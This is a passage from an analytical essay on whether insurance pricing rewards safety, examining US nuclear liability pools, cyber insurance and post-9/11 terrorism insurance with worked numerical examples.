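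ANI also adjusts premiums after the fact. It puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve for claims and, ten years later, returns some of it according to the whole industry's losses. Operators got back 92% of the reserve from their 2008 premiums but only 21.5% of the reserve from 1989. Because this experience rating covers the industry as a group, a plant that avoids a claim shares the resulting refund with every other policyholder, so the refund gives it little extra reason to be careful.

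### Does the factor measure safety, and does it change anything?

In *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, Gudgel (2023) compares liability and property premiums with measures of plant safety. Citing Gudgel's research, Trout reports that ANI's factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO is an industry body that inspects its members' plants and usually keeps the index private. Trout does not say how strong the correlations are.

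The agreement suggests that ANI's engineers are not scoring plants arbitrarily. But some of it may arise because ANI counts a plant's record with regulators when it sets the premium. ANI also says it communicates openly with the NRC and INPO to avoid duplicating their work. If all three organizations overlooked the same danger, their scores would still agree.

ANI's claims history is a poor check on the scores. By the end of 2018, ANI had spent about $371 million responding to 243 incidents, and ten class actions accounted for 78% of that spending. The cost of defending a claim was unrelated to the amount of radiation involved. Unlike Pennsylvania's workers' compensation bureau, ANI has no long record of accidents to test its credits and charges against.

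The correlations also don't show whether the premium made any plant safer. A well-run plant would get good scores from ANI, the NRC and INPO even if its managers ignored the premium. Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), concludes from case studies of nuclear power, pollution and healthcare cybersecurity that insurance can improve firms' safety. No one appears to have separated the effect of ANI's factor from the effects of regulation and peer review, which would be hard because every plant is subject to all three at once.

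The premiums are so small relative to a reactor's revenue that pricing is unlikely to have a large effect on safety. In 2019, the average premium for the full $450 million of cover then available was $987,000 at a site with one reactor, $1.5 million with two and $1.9 million with three. Arceneaux and colleagues do not give the usual size of the credits and charges for performance. But a 20% surcharge at the average one-reactor site would cost about $197,000 a year, and the operator might get much of that back ten years later. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns that much in about five hours. The NRC can order a plant to stay closed until its operator fixes a problem, which would cost the operator of the same reactor almost $1 million a day in lost revenue.

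ANI may have more influence through its recommendations than through its surcharges. An operator needs liability cover to keep its license, and ANI runs the only pool that sells it, so a threat to cancel the policy would be far more serious than a higher premium. Such a threat would work like a condition of cover, and insurers can set conditions more easily than accurate discounts.

### One accident in 400 reactor-years, or one in 20,000?

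Trout offers evidence that nuclear insurers can judge rare risks. In 1975, a government-commissioned study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen put the chance of core damage at one in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) examined a possible fund for dismantling reactors. According to Trout, their analysis of insurance premiums implied a serious accident about once every 400 reactor-years, 50 times as often as Rasmussen's estimate. Trout adds that a 1992 NRC study of actual events showed the insurers' figure to be more accurate.

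The two figures measure slightly different things. Rasmussen's team estimated how often equipment failures and human errors would melt a reactor's core. A premium covers serious accidents, smaller claims and the insurer's loading, so anyone converting it into an accident rate has to decide how much of it pays for serious accidents and how large those accidents would be.

The accident rate implied by the 2019 premiums depends heavily on these choices. If the whole $987,000 paid for accidents that used up the $450 million policy, it would imply one such accident every 456 reactor-years. If operators eventually got back 70% of the premium, as they did for 2008, the remaining $296,000 would imply one every 1,520 reactor-years. Subtracting expenses and smaller claims would lower the implied rate further.

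Core damage does not always cause great harm to the public. Three Mile Island destroyed much of a reactor's core, but the liability claims stayed within the site's private insurance. The NRC's safety targets reflect this difference. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release of radiation before people can be protected should occur less than once in 100,000.

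The accident record counts against Rasmussen's figure, at least for the reactors of the 1970s. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years when Three Mile Island happened. If the chance of core damage had been one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of an accident by then would have been only about 2.5%. But the insurers' apparent accuracy in 1981 is less impressive because the accident had happened two years earlier, and anyone dividing one accident by the years of operation would have reached a similar number.

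American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core-damage accident, whereas a rate of one in 400 would have produced about ten. Reactors may have become much safer after 1979, as regulators and operators learned from the accident, in which case a figure near one in 400 could have been reasonable for the early reactors and far too high for later ones. Yet the simplest calculation from the 2019 premium still gives one in 456, after four decades without such an accident. That figure probably reflects caution and the cost of providing cover more than a belief about how often reactors melt down.

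Insurers seem to have become more comfortable with the risk. The pool's members kept 31% of it in 1998 and 66% in 2019, passing the rest to reinsurers. Trout takes this as a sign of growing confidence in their pricing. But the pool offered less cover in 2019 ($450 million) than in 1957 ($60 million, or $546 million in 2019 prices). The pool has sold stable and profitable cover for more than 60 years partly because its policies have always left the largest losses to others.

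### The insurers' pool and the operators' mutual

Plant operators also own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to the plants, whereas ANI covers harm to the public. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* traces this kind of mutual insurance to NEIL's forerunner in 1973. ANI also insured plants against damage until the late 1990s.

A mutual's owners are its customers, so they keep the savings when it prevents losses. They also have a reason to watch each other, because they may have to help pay for each other's losses. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary* reports that NEIL can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium if it runs short of money. A member that normally pays $3 million could owe $30 million more because of another member's mistake. NEIL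 has never used this power. It employs nuclear engineers and works closely with members to prevent losses.

Trout says scholars agree that mutuals prevent more losses than investor-owned insurers, and notes that nearly all the best-known successes of insurers acting as private regulators involve mutuals. Besides the financial incentive, members may find it easier to judge each other's conduct and harder to hide their own.

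These success stories may exaggerate the benefit of mutual ownership. Careful firms have more reason to join a mutual with other careful firms, so a mutual could have low losses without making anyone safer. Mutuals also tend to specialize in one industry, which may explain much of their success. ANI is investor-owned, but it also employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants. It has no competitor that could win over a customer after ANI had paid to make the plant safer. Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses, which suggests that a lack of competition could matter as much as ownership.

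Comparing NEIL's losses with ANI's would not settle the question, because damage to a turbine and a neighbor's cancer claim have little in common. The two insurers also share risks. In 2019, NEIL reinsured 27% of the liability under ANI's policies, and ANI reinsures part of NEIL's property cover. A better test might take plants that moved their property insurance from ANI to NEIL in the late 1990s and compare their losses before and after the move. Researchers would still have to account for changes in regulation and plant management at the time.

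## Cyber insurance and losses that strike many firms at once

Unlike the American nuclear pool, which has no competitor and inspects the few dozen sites it insures, cyber insurers compete for customers, rarely visit them, and can receive claims from thousands of them after a single incident.

A cyber policy pays for losses from attacks on a firm's computer systems, and sometimes from accidental failures. It may cover income the firm loses while its systems are down, the cost of investigating a breach, and lawsuits by people whose data the attackers stole. Cyber insurance grew after California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to tell residents about breaches of their personal information, and customers began to sue.

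In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the hope was that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and lower premiums for companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff think this largely did not happen, and they expect no better from AI insurance.

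### From a questionnaire to a price

Applicants usually start by filling in a questionnaire. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected 34 different questionnaires that insurers had filed with regulators in New York, Pennsylvania and California (*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, 2019). The median questionnaire had 26 questions. Most questionnaires asked what sensitive data the firm held and whether it had written security policies, but few asked much about its computer systems, and only one asked how much it spent on security.

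The answers can be true and still mislead. A company that says it encrypts its data may do so badly, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out. A company that says it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, may have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

Large applicants often skip the application form. For *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore (2020) interviewed nine underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, in the Lloyd's of London market. Brokers pushed the underwriters to assess large clients in meetings or phone calls, where some questions went unanswered. One underwriter said a firm could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on.

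Insurers now also use software to look for weaknesses in the parts of an applicant's network that are visible from the internet. A scan takes minutes, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), and insurers can repeat it during the policy. Some insurers also get information about customers' settings from cloud providers, which rent out computing power and storage. Many insurers refuse to cover a firm that lacks certain controls, most often multi-factor authentication.

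The price may depend on little of this. In a presentation of their study, Romanosky and colleagues describe one insurer that assumed every small business had a 0.2% yearly chance of a computer attack costing $49,800. The expected loss was therefore about $100, and the insurer charged everyone $153. Some insurers told regulators that they had set their rates by looking at competitors' rates, which Romanosky and colleagues call guesses.

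More elaborate formulas start with the firm's size. In one schedule, the base rate is $5,000 for a firm with assets of up to $100 million and $45,000 for one with $75 billion to $100 billion. Insurers then multiply the rate by a factor for the sector, from 0.85 for builders to 1.20 for hospitals. A California insurer also applied a factor of 0.80 to 0.90 if the firm had a security policy and reviewed it every year, and 1.10 to 1.20 if it did neither.

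For a firm with $200 million in assets and a $5 million policy limit, these figures give a premium of about $20,900 before the security factor and between $16,700 and $25,100 after it. The difference is substantial, and some formulas multiply several such factors together. But a firm can earn the lower premium here by writing a document and rereading it once a year, and 45% of the pricing formulas that Romanosky and colleagues examined did not include security at all.

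For smaller firms, even the largest discount is worth little. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) used California filings to put the premium for an information company with $40 million in revenue at $3,630, with discounts of up to 25%, or about $900. If the company had 200 employees and multi-factor authentication cost $3 a month for each, the discount would cover about an eighth of the $7,200 yearly cost.

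Discounts are small partly because the insurer pays for only part of the damage. Trout and colleagues report that in the average breach at an insured business, insurance covers 28% of the losses. A firm that bears the other 72% will buy the $7,200 control without any discount if the control prevents more than $10,000 of expected losses a year. If the control prevents less than $7,200, it isn't worth buying. Even if the insurer passed on its whole saving, the discount would change the firm's decision only when the control prevents between $7,200 and $10,000 of expected losses a year.

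Woods and Moore similarly conclude that discounts affect security spending only at the margin. The underwriters they interviewed gave discounts for a general impression of good security and could not say what any single control was worth. Woods and Moore compare the discounts to student cinema tickets, which reward people for being students but hardly persuade anyone to enroll.

### Ten thousand customers and one cloud provider

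An insurer with many customers can usually expect their good and bad luck to average out. This works much less well if their losses are correlated, meaning that they tend to happen together. Suppose each of *n* similar customers has losses with variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, where 0 means their losses are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. Then:

*Variance of the average loss = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]*

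This is the sum of the *n* variances, each σ², and the *n(n − 1)* covariances, each ρσ², divided by *n²*. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the insurer adds customers, but the second stays the same. The table gives the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

| Customers | Independent losses | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100σ | 0.141σ |
| 10,000 | 0.010σ | 0.100σ |
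| 1,000,000 | 0.001σ | 0.100σ |

With 10,000 customers, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the average loss ten times as variable. Adding another 990,000 customers hardly helps.

A rare shared event is enough to produce this correlation. Suppose each of 10,000 firms has a 2% yearly chance of losing $1 million, so the insurer expects to pay $200 million a year. Of that 2%, 1.86 percentage points come from the firm's own weaknesses, and the other 0.14 come from the failure of a big cloud provider, which happens once a century and hits 14% of the firms at once. This failure accounts for only 7% of expected losses, but in the year it happens, the insurer owes about $1.6 billion.

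To survive that year, the insurer needs about $1.4 billion more than it collects for expected losses, or $140,000 per customer. If investors want 10% a year for putting this money at risk, each customer has to pay $14,000 on top of its $20,000 in expected losses. A firm that halves the risk from its own weaknesses saves the insurer $9,300, which is 47% of the expected losses but only 27% of the $34,000 total. The firm can do little about the $14,000 except switch to a less popular provider, and it would gain from that only if the insurer took the choice of provider into account when setting the premium.

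Insurers share this cost with reinsurers, who also cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Those disasters rarely coincide with a cloud failure, so a reinsurer can hold less extra capital for it. Reinsurers took 50% to 65% of the world's cyber premiums in 2022, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. But five companies account for about 62% of cyber reinsurance, and the possible losses are large compared with premiums. One 2023 estimate cited by Trout put the insured loss from a once-in-250-years event in the United States at $30 billion, about three times that year's premiums.

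### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and destroyed data on their computers. The United States and other governments blamed the Russian military. Trout puts the insured losses at $3 billion and notes that American cyber insurers still paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. Trout takes this as a sign that the insurers had priced such attacks well.

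The figures don't support that conclusion. American cyber premiums were then roughly $2 billion a year, so a loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) of 32.4% means about $650 million in claims from all causes. Other kinds of insurance probably paid most of the $3 billion, which is partly why cyber insurers did well in 2017. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, which had no separate charge for cyberattack coverage.

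Merck's insurers refused to pay for its losses from the NotPetya attack, arguing that the policies excluded acts of war. Two New Jersey courts ruled that the exclusion did not apply, and the insurers still contesting the claim settled in January 2024. Insurers have since tightened the wording, and many cyber policies now exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. Insurers have also asked the government to cover part of the largest losses.

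Exclusions protect an insurer from correlated losses that it cannot price. The firm bears those losses instead, which gives it a reason to install updates and keep backups. But whether a war exclusion applies depends on who launched the attack, which the firm cannot control and may never find out.

An exclusion for firms that fail to install security updates would reward care more directly. NotPetya, for example, exploited a flaw that companies could have patched. Woods and Moore found that cyber policies rarely contained such an exclusion. Brokers earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more by negotiating broader cover than by accepting strict conditions for a lower price. In the first case of its kind, an insurer refused to pay Cottage Health System because Cottage had used factory-default settings and outdated software after stating otherwise in its application. People in the industry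 commonly responded that Cottage should have negotiated the security condition out of its contract.

### Ransomware, repricing and the CrowdStrike outage

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays the attacker. Claims surged in 2019 and 2020, and insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. Total U.S. cyber premiums rose 61% in 2021 and another 48% in 2022, according to the NAIC. At U.S.-based insurers, premiums rose 75% in 2021 while the number of policies fell 7%, so the average premium per policy rose by almost 90%.

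Trout blames the losses on a failure to foresee the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on less secure systems, rather than a failure to price cyber risk. This is too generous to insurers, because the surge began before the pandemic and criminals had an obvious reason to repeat a profitable crime. Past claims were a poor guide for pricing because the threat changes when attackers find a better method.

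A firm whose premium doubled because criminals had attacked other firms learned little about its own security. But the surge in premiums gave insurers more power to set conditions. Woods, in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, argues that for the first two decades of cyber insurance, applicants and brokers looked for the insurers with the lowest standards and prices. Ransomware created an opportunity for insurers that could judge risk accurately and push customers toward better security. Trout and colleagues think that if insurers had set common minimum standards earlier, multi-factor authentication would have spread sooner and premiums would have risen less.

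In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Early estimates of insured losses ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion, and premiums did not rise much afterward. CrowdStrike sells software that detects attacks on individual computers, and cyber insurers give discounts to firms that use such software. A measure that makes each firm safer can therefore also make it more likely that many firms suffer losses at once.

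In the earlier example, suppose all 10,000 firms install the same security product. It cuts the risk from each firm's own weaknesses from 1.86% to 1.4%, but the once-a-century failure now hits 28% of firms instead of 14%. Each firm's expected loss falls from $20,000 to $16,800, while the capital cost per firm rises from $14,000 to $28,000. An insurer that looked at one applicant at a time would still offer a discount for the product.

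Cyber insurance has since become cheaper for buyers and less profitable for insurers. The rating agency AM Best found that the American cyber loss ratio rose to 53% in 2025, the first time it had passed 50% since the ransomware surge. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that prices still fell in the first quarter of 2026, the eighth quarterly fall in a row. Total premiums rose from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion in 2025, but mostly because one insurer moved existing business into the United States, as Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) explains.

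Insurers raised prices immediately after the ransomware surge. This time, prices were falling even faster as losses rose, an AM Best analyst told Reinsurance News. When insurers compete this hard for customers, a firm that dislikes one insurer's security conditions can more easily find an insurer with weaker conditions.

AI may make this a bad time to relax standards. The rating agency Fitch expects that, in the short to medium term, AI tools such as Anthropic's Mythos model will find software flaws faster than companies can fix them (Claims Journal, *AI Use in Cybersecurity Could Show Holes in Short Term, Says Fitch*, 2026).

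Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, but if that share stays the same, more flaws will mean more attacks. A flaw in widely used software also exposes many customers at once, so it can raise the correlation between losses as well as each firm's risk. An insurer that sends a questionnaire once a year will learn little about how quickly a firm installs updates. It could learn more from repeated outside scans, at least about systems that face the internet.

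### A profitable portfolio can hide poor pricing

Cyber insurance has been profitable in most years, and Trout reasonably concludes that insurers price it well in aggregate. But Trout accepts that this is little evidence about how well they price each customer.

Suppose half of an insurer's customers have expected losses of $10,000 a year, the other half have expected losses of $30,000, and all of them pay $40,000. The loss ratio is 50%, within the usual target range of 40% to 60%. Yet if a risky firm became as safe as the safer half, the insurer would save $20,000 a year and the firm's premium would not fall. An insurer can charge everyone the same price and keep its loss ratio on target for decades, particularly if it can raise that price after a bad year and exclude the losses it fears most.

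Safe firms can go on subsidizing riskier ones even when insurers compete. In theory, a rival that could identify the safe firms would offer them a lower price, but identifying them costs money, and brokers may take applicants to an insurer that asks fewer questions.

### Has insurance made firms more secure?

Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurance has done little to strengthen security. In 2020, Woods and Moore more cautiously called cyber insurance a weak form of governance "at present". Their interviews took place before insurers repriced policies and tightened requirements, so they are better evidence about discounts in a buyer's market than about insurers' later requirements.

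Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, are more optimistic. They point out that the quarter of large cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios consistently had ratios more than 20% below the market's, and 29% below on average over several years. The gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They argue that accurate pricing alone cannot explain such large differences, and that insurers must also have reduced losses by selecting customers carefully, requiring controls and giving advice.

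This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison sorts insurers by their loss ratios, the same results it is meant to explain. Among the 20 largest groups in NAIC's 2024 figures, the five lowest loss ratios average 24% and the five highest average 85%. Sorting would produce a gap even if the groups differed only by luck, and the gap would tend to widen in a year with more large claims. Low loss ratios at the same insurers year after year would be more convincing, but those insurers might still have chosen safer customers or charged higher prices without making anyone more secure.

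Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses, in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Few studies of risk-rated premiums compare insured firms with a wider group, as this survey does. But firms that could qualify for cover may already have been improving their security faster than others, so selection could explain the entire difference.

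Insurance may also attract criminals. A ransomware gang can demand more from a victim whose insurer will pay, and the profits can fund attacks on firms with no insurance. Car insurers mostly avoid this form of moral hazard, because a driver's insurance doesn't make other people want to crash into the car. Partly for this reason, a fall in losses among insured firms would not be enough to show that insurance had reduced cybercrime overall.

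Cyber insurance helps most clearly after an attack. All nine underwriters whom Woods and Moore interviewed thought the lawyers, investigators and other specialists insurers provide reduce the cost of an incident. NAIC reports that the average ransom paid by one large broker's American clients fell 77% in 2024, and credits better security and negotiation. Negotiators can save a firm a lot of money without making another attack less likely.

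Insurers have probably done the most for prevention by requiring basic controls, especially multi-factor authentication, when firms had few other places to buy cover. There is much less evidence that premium discounts changed firms' behavior.

Even the benefit of the required controls is hard to measure. An insurer would estimate it by comparing claims from similar firms with and without a control. But firms that have multi-factor authentication tend to be careful in other ways, and an application may not show whether the control was working on the day of an attack. An investigation after the attack could establish that, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers overseeing it sometimes don't want the finding written down, because people suing the firm could use it in court. In 2021, several large insurers set up a company, CyberAcuView, to pool their claims data. More claims would make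 the comparison more precise, but only if the files record which controls had failed.

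## Pricing terrorism after 11 September 2001

Terrorism insurers have very few large attacks to learn from, while cyber insurers see thousands of attacks a year, even if they learn little about why each one succeeded. Terrorists also choose their targets. Yet insurers have sold terrorism cover at a separate price for more than twenty years, which makes it a good test of whether they can price a danger with almost no usable loss history.

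Before September 11, 2001, American insurers hardly tried to price terrorism risk. Standard commercial policies covered terrorism, as Hemenway (2026) explains in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*, and Trout notes that they typically did so at no extra charge. Yet the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center had already cost insurers $800 million in property and business losses, in 2005 dollars, according to Mitchell and Silke (2023) in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models in the Insurance Sector*.

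An Irish Republican Army bombing in London had a much larger effect on the market. The bomb, which exploded near the Baltic Exchange in 1992, killed three people and did about £800 million of damage. Within months, major European reinsurers announced that they would exclude terrorism from their standard policies, but American insurers did not change theirs. The British government then agreed to pay 90% of any claims that premiums could not cover.

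The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any earlier event. Reinsurers bore about two-thirds of the loss, and both they and the insurers then began to exclude terrorism. Where cover was still available, its price could rise sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the rate on line, which is the premium divided by the policy limit, rose more than 275-fold. This exceeded any increase in the airport's risk, because the old price had been far too low and too few insurers were willing to risk their remaining capital.

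Insurers had paid for a bombing of the World Trade Center in 1993, so Trout's description of the 2001 attacks as an "unknown unknown", a risk that insurers had not considered at all, is true only of their scale. The insurers' more avoidable mistake was not working out how much insured property stood close together in Manhattan.

### From hurricanes to truck bombs

Insurers already had catastrophe models for adding up such losses. These models simulate possible disasters, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, and calculate what an insurer would pay in each. They combine a list of events and the yearly chance of each with data on the insured buildings, including their location, value and construction. They then estimate how much damage each event would do and apply the deductibles and limits in the insurer's policies.

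Suppose an insurer covers two office towers on the same street, each worth $200 million. Each policy has a $10 million deductible and pays up to $100 million above it. A very small model might contain three events:

| Event | Yearly chance | Damage to tower A | Damage to tower B | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bomb at A | 0.5% | $20 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Truck bomb at A | 0.1% | $120 million | $30 million | $120 million |
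| Aircraft crash | 0.01% | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Multiplying each payment by its yearly probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $190,000 a year. The model also produces an exceedance probability curve, which shows the chance that a year's losses will reach or exceed a given amount. Ignoring the chance of two events in one year, the insurer has a 0.61% chance of paying at least $10 million, a 0.11% chance of paying at least $120 million and a 0.01% chance of paying $200 million. It can use the curve to decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance to buy.

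For hurricanes, modelers can take much of this from weather records and physics. For terrorism, they had to replace several parts:

| What the model needs | Hurricanes | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Where events happen | Recorded storm tracks | Lists of likely targets, ranked with expert judgment and game theory |
| What happens | Wind and flooding based on past storms | Simulated attacks, from truck bombs to anthrax |
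| How often | Long storm records | Expert opinion, usually combined with records of past attacks |

A storm does not change course because a town has built a seawall, a paper by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter pointed out, according to Insurance Journal (2002). A terrorist group, however, may well change its plans when it sees a new barrier. Game theory studies how people choose when the result also depends on what others do. The modeling company RMS put game theory at the center of the model it launched in September 2002 and also drew on the judgments of senior American officials, Insurance Journal reported at the time.

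Mitchell and Silke compare the three models that insurers mainly use. The RMS model has about 7,000 targets, mostly prominent sites in large cities. Touchstone, from the modeling company AIR, has about 300,000, all of them in the United States. Guy Carpenter's Sunstone has about 1.3 million around the world and includes shootings and small bombs, which the other two leave out. Mitchell, who works for Guy Carpenter, and Silke conclude that these differences can lead to entirely different prices. But they worked from the models' technical documents and did not run the models on the same buildings to measure the difference in price.

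### How much damage, and how often

The models are most useful for "what if" questions. An insurer can estimate how much damage a truck carrying five tons of explosive would do to the buildings it covers near a particular address. Engineers can test how glass and concrete respond to a blast, whereas modelers of AI catastrophes have no such test. An insurer can also find the 250-meter circle that contains the most insured value and stop selling cover there when the total gets too high. This addresses the mistake insurers made in Manhattan without requiring them to know how often terrorists attack.

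Even these estimates have flaws. Sunstone's damage estimates leave out a building's height and construction, which the other two models include. RMS searches for concentrations of value by laying a grid of circles over a map. Two neighboring towers can fall into different circles, so the insurer may underestimate its worst loss. Better engineering and mapping can correct errors like these.

The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate. Guy Carpenter (2014) warned that this makes the models' probabilities considerably uncertain. In Insurance Journal's *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk* (2003), an AIR manager said the company estimated frequency from expert opinion.

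AIR uses the Delphi method, in which experts typically give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. AIR's experts have included people from the FBI and the CIA. They divide a plot into steps and estimate each step's chance of success and the time, skill and resources it would take. This method is disciplined and takes some account of plots that the authorities would stop. But experts who rely on much the same intelligence can agree and still be wrong.

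Sunstone relies more on past attacks. It gives an attack from the last five years a weight of 65%, which falls to 25% after five years, 8% after ten and 2% after 25. The weight of the September 11 attacks therefore fell from 8% to 2% in September 2026. Analysts can then adjust the frequency of each combination of attack and target by up to 20% in either direction. The model counts attacks that happened but not plots that the police stopped, so it cannot distinguish a country with few terrorists from one with many terrorists and good police.

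Years without a large attack are weak evidence about how often such attacks happen. The federal terrorism insurance program, which Congress created in 2002, has never had to pay a claim, according to the Office of Congressman Mike Flood's *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026). If an attack large enough to require a payment happened once every 20 years on average, the chance of 24 years without one would be 30%. If it happened once every 100 years, the chance would be 79%. The record therefore favors the lower rate by a factor of only about 2.6, too little to persuade an expert who has good reasons to believe the higher one.

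An error in the overall frequency of attacks matters more for rewarding precautions than for ranking buildings. A model that overstates every chance fivefold can still correctly rank tower A as riskier than tower B. But suppose A's owner could strengthen the tower for $20,000 a year, which would cut the damage from a truck bomb from $120 million to $80 million and the insurer's payout by $30 million. If the yearly chance of a bombing is 1 in 1,000, the work saves the insurer an average of $30,000 a year, enough to fund a discount that covers the work. If the chance is really 1 in 5,000, the insurer saves only $6,000 a year, and the work costs more than it saves the insurer and the owner combined.

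### The federal backstop

Uncertainty about the frequency of attacks also makes insurers reluctant to sell cover at all, as the RMS modeler Gordon Woo (2005) told Congress in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*. Congress had addressed that reluctance in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, partly because it feared that a lack of cover would delay construction. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the program's current terms.

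Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers must offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on terms that do not differ materially from the rest of the policy. The Act does not set the price or require customers to buy. If the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and the industry's insured losses pass $200 million in a year, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, which is 20% of the insurer's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance in the previous year. Neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay for losses beyond an industry total of $100 billion a year.

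Suppose an insurer collects $5 billion in these premiums and then loses $3 billion in an attack. It pays the first $1 billion and 20% of the other $2 billion, for a total of $1.4 billion, and the government pays the remaining $1.6 billion. If no other insurer received federal money, the Treasury would have to recover 140% of its payment, or $2.24 billion, through surcharges on commercial policies. The Treasury can choose not to recover some or all of the money only after very large attacks, and the threshold for 2026 is based on industry losses of $58.7 billion.

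The surcharges fall on all policyholders in the affected kinds of insurance, even those who never bought terrorism cover. A careful owner pays at the same rate as a careless one, much as a careful nuclear operator shares the cost of another operator's accident. The backstop also weakens the insurer's reason to reward precautions against the largest attacks. Once the insurer in the example has passed its deductible, a precaution that prevents $30 million of damage saves it only $6 million. An attack on one building would usually leave a large insurer below its deductible, so the insurer would keep the whole saving.

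From 2003 to 2025, insurers collected about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums, not counting captives. The September 11 attacks cost them slightly less, about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. As with nuclear premiums, the premium total shouldn't be converted directly into an attack rate. The conversion is further complicated here because the government would pay part of a large loss.

Congress has voted to extend the program, which is scheduled to expire at the end of 2027. Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026) reports that the House passed its own bill in June 2026 by 373 votes to 15. The Senate approved a different version in September. On December 8, the House passed the Senate's version, which extends the program until 2034, and sent it to President Trump for signature, according to Hemenway's *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to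 President's Desk* (2026).

In that article, Jimi Grande, a lobbyist for mutual insurers, argues that no insurer can model terrorists' changing tactics on its own. The insurers Grande represents benefit from the program, but the argument is largely right about how often attacks will happen. It is less convincing about damage, which insurers can estimate well enough to limit their losses in any one place.

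### Do premiums reward security?

Terrorism premiums vary with location and property type. Touchstone divides 274 American metropolitan areas into five tiers of risk, and the Treasury finds that terrorism cover makes up a larger share of the premium for places of worship than for other policyholders. Location ratings were contentious from the start. When AIR put Washington in its highest tier, the city's insurance regulator complained that the data were too limited to predict human behavior, as Lyon recounts in *Modelling the unthinkable*.

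An owner cannot move an office tower out of Washington, and a high citywide rate gives no reason to protect the tower better. The rate could influence where a company puts its next office, but only if it is large enough to matter compared with rent and wages.

RMS and Touchstone adjust expected damage for a building's construction, which an owner can change, so a stronger building could in principle earn a lower premium. RMS also factors citywide security into its estimate of the chance of an attack. According to Mitchell and Silke, however, none of the three models lowers that estimate for a particular building because it has guards or barriers.

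Underwriters can still consider such precautions separately. Woo describes in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* how site security surveys helped insurers avoid the worst risks in Europe and Asia before 2001. Refusing to insure poorly protected buildings improves safety only if some owners improve their security to get cover.

There is little evidence here that discounts changed what owners did. Mitchell and Silke say that the models can directly or indirectly encourage owners to protect their buildings, but do not test this. The law requires the Treasury to report on the price and availability of cover and on the program's effects on insurers, but does not specifically require it to report on whether policyholders became safer.

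Discounts on terrorism premiums probably do little to improve security at ordinary businesses, because the premiums are small. Terrorism cover has cost 1% to 2% of total premiums in the kinds of insurance that the program covers. At that rate, a business that pays $100,000 for those policies pays $1,000 to $2,000 for terrorism cover. A 25% discount for good security would save it $250 to $500 a year, less than a week's pay for a guard. The owner of a famous skyscraper may pay much more and so have a stronger incentive.

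Even a discount that worked might not prevent many attacks, because attackers can choose a less protected target. Suppose two similar towers each face a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an attack that would cost $100 million. One owner installs barriers that cut the chance at that tower by 80%, but three-quarters of the attacks that the barriers deter happen at the other tower instead:

| | Expected loss before | Expected loss after |
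|---|---|---|
| Tower with barriers | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Other tower | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Both | $200,000 | $180,000 |

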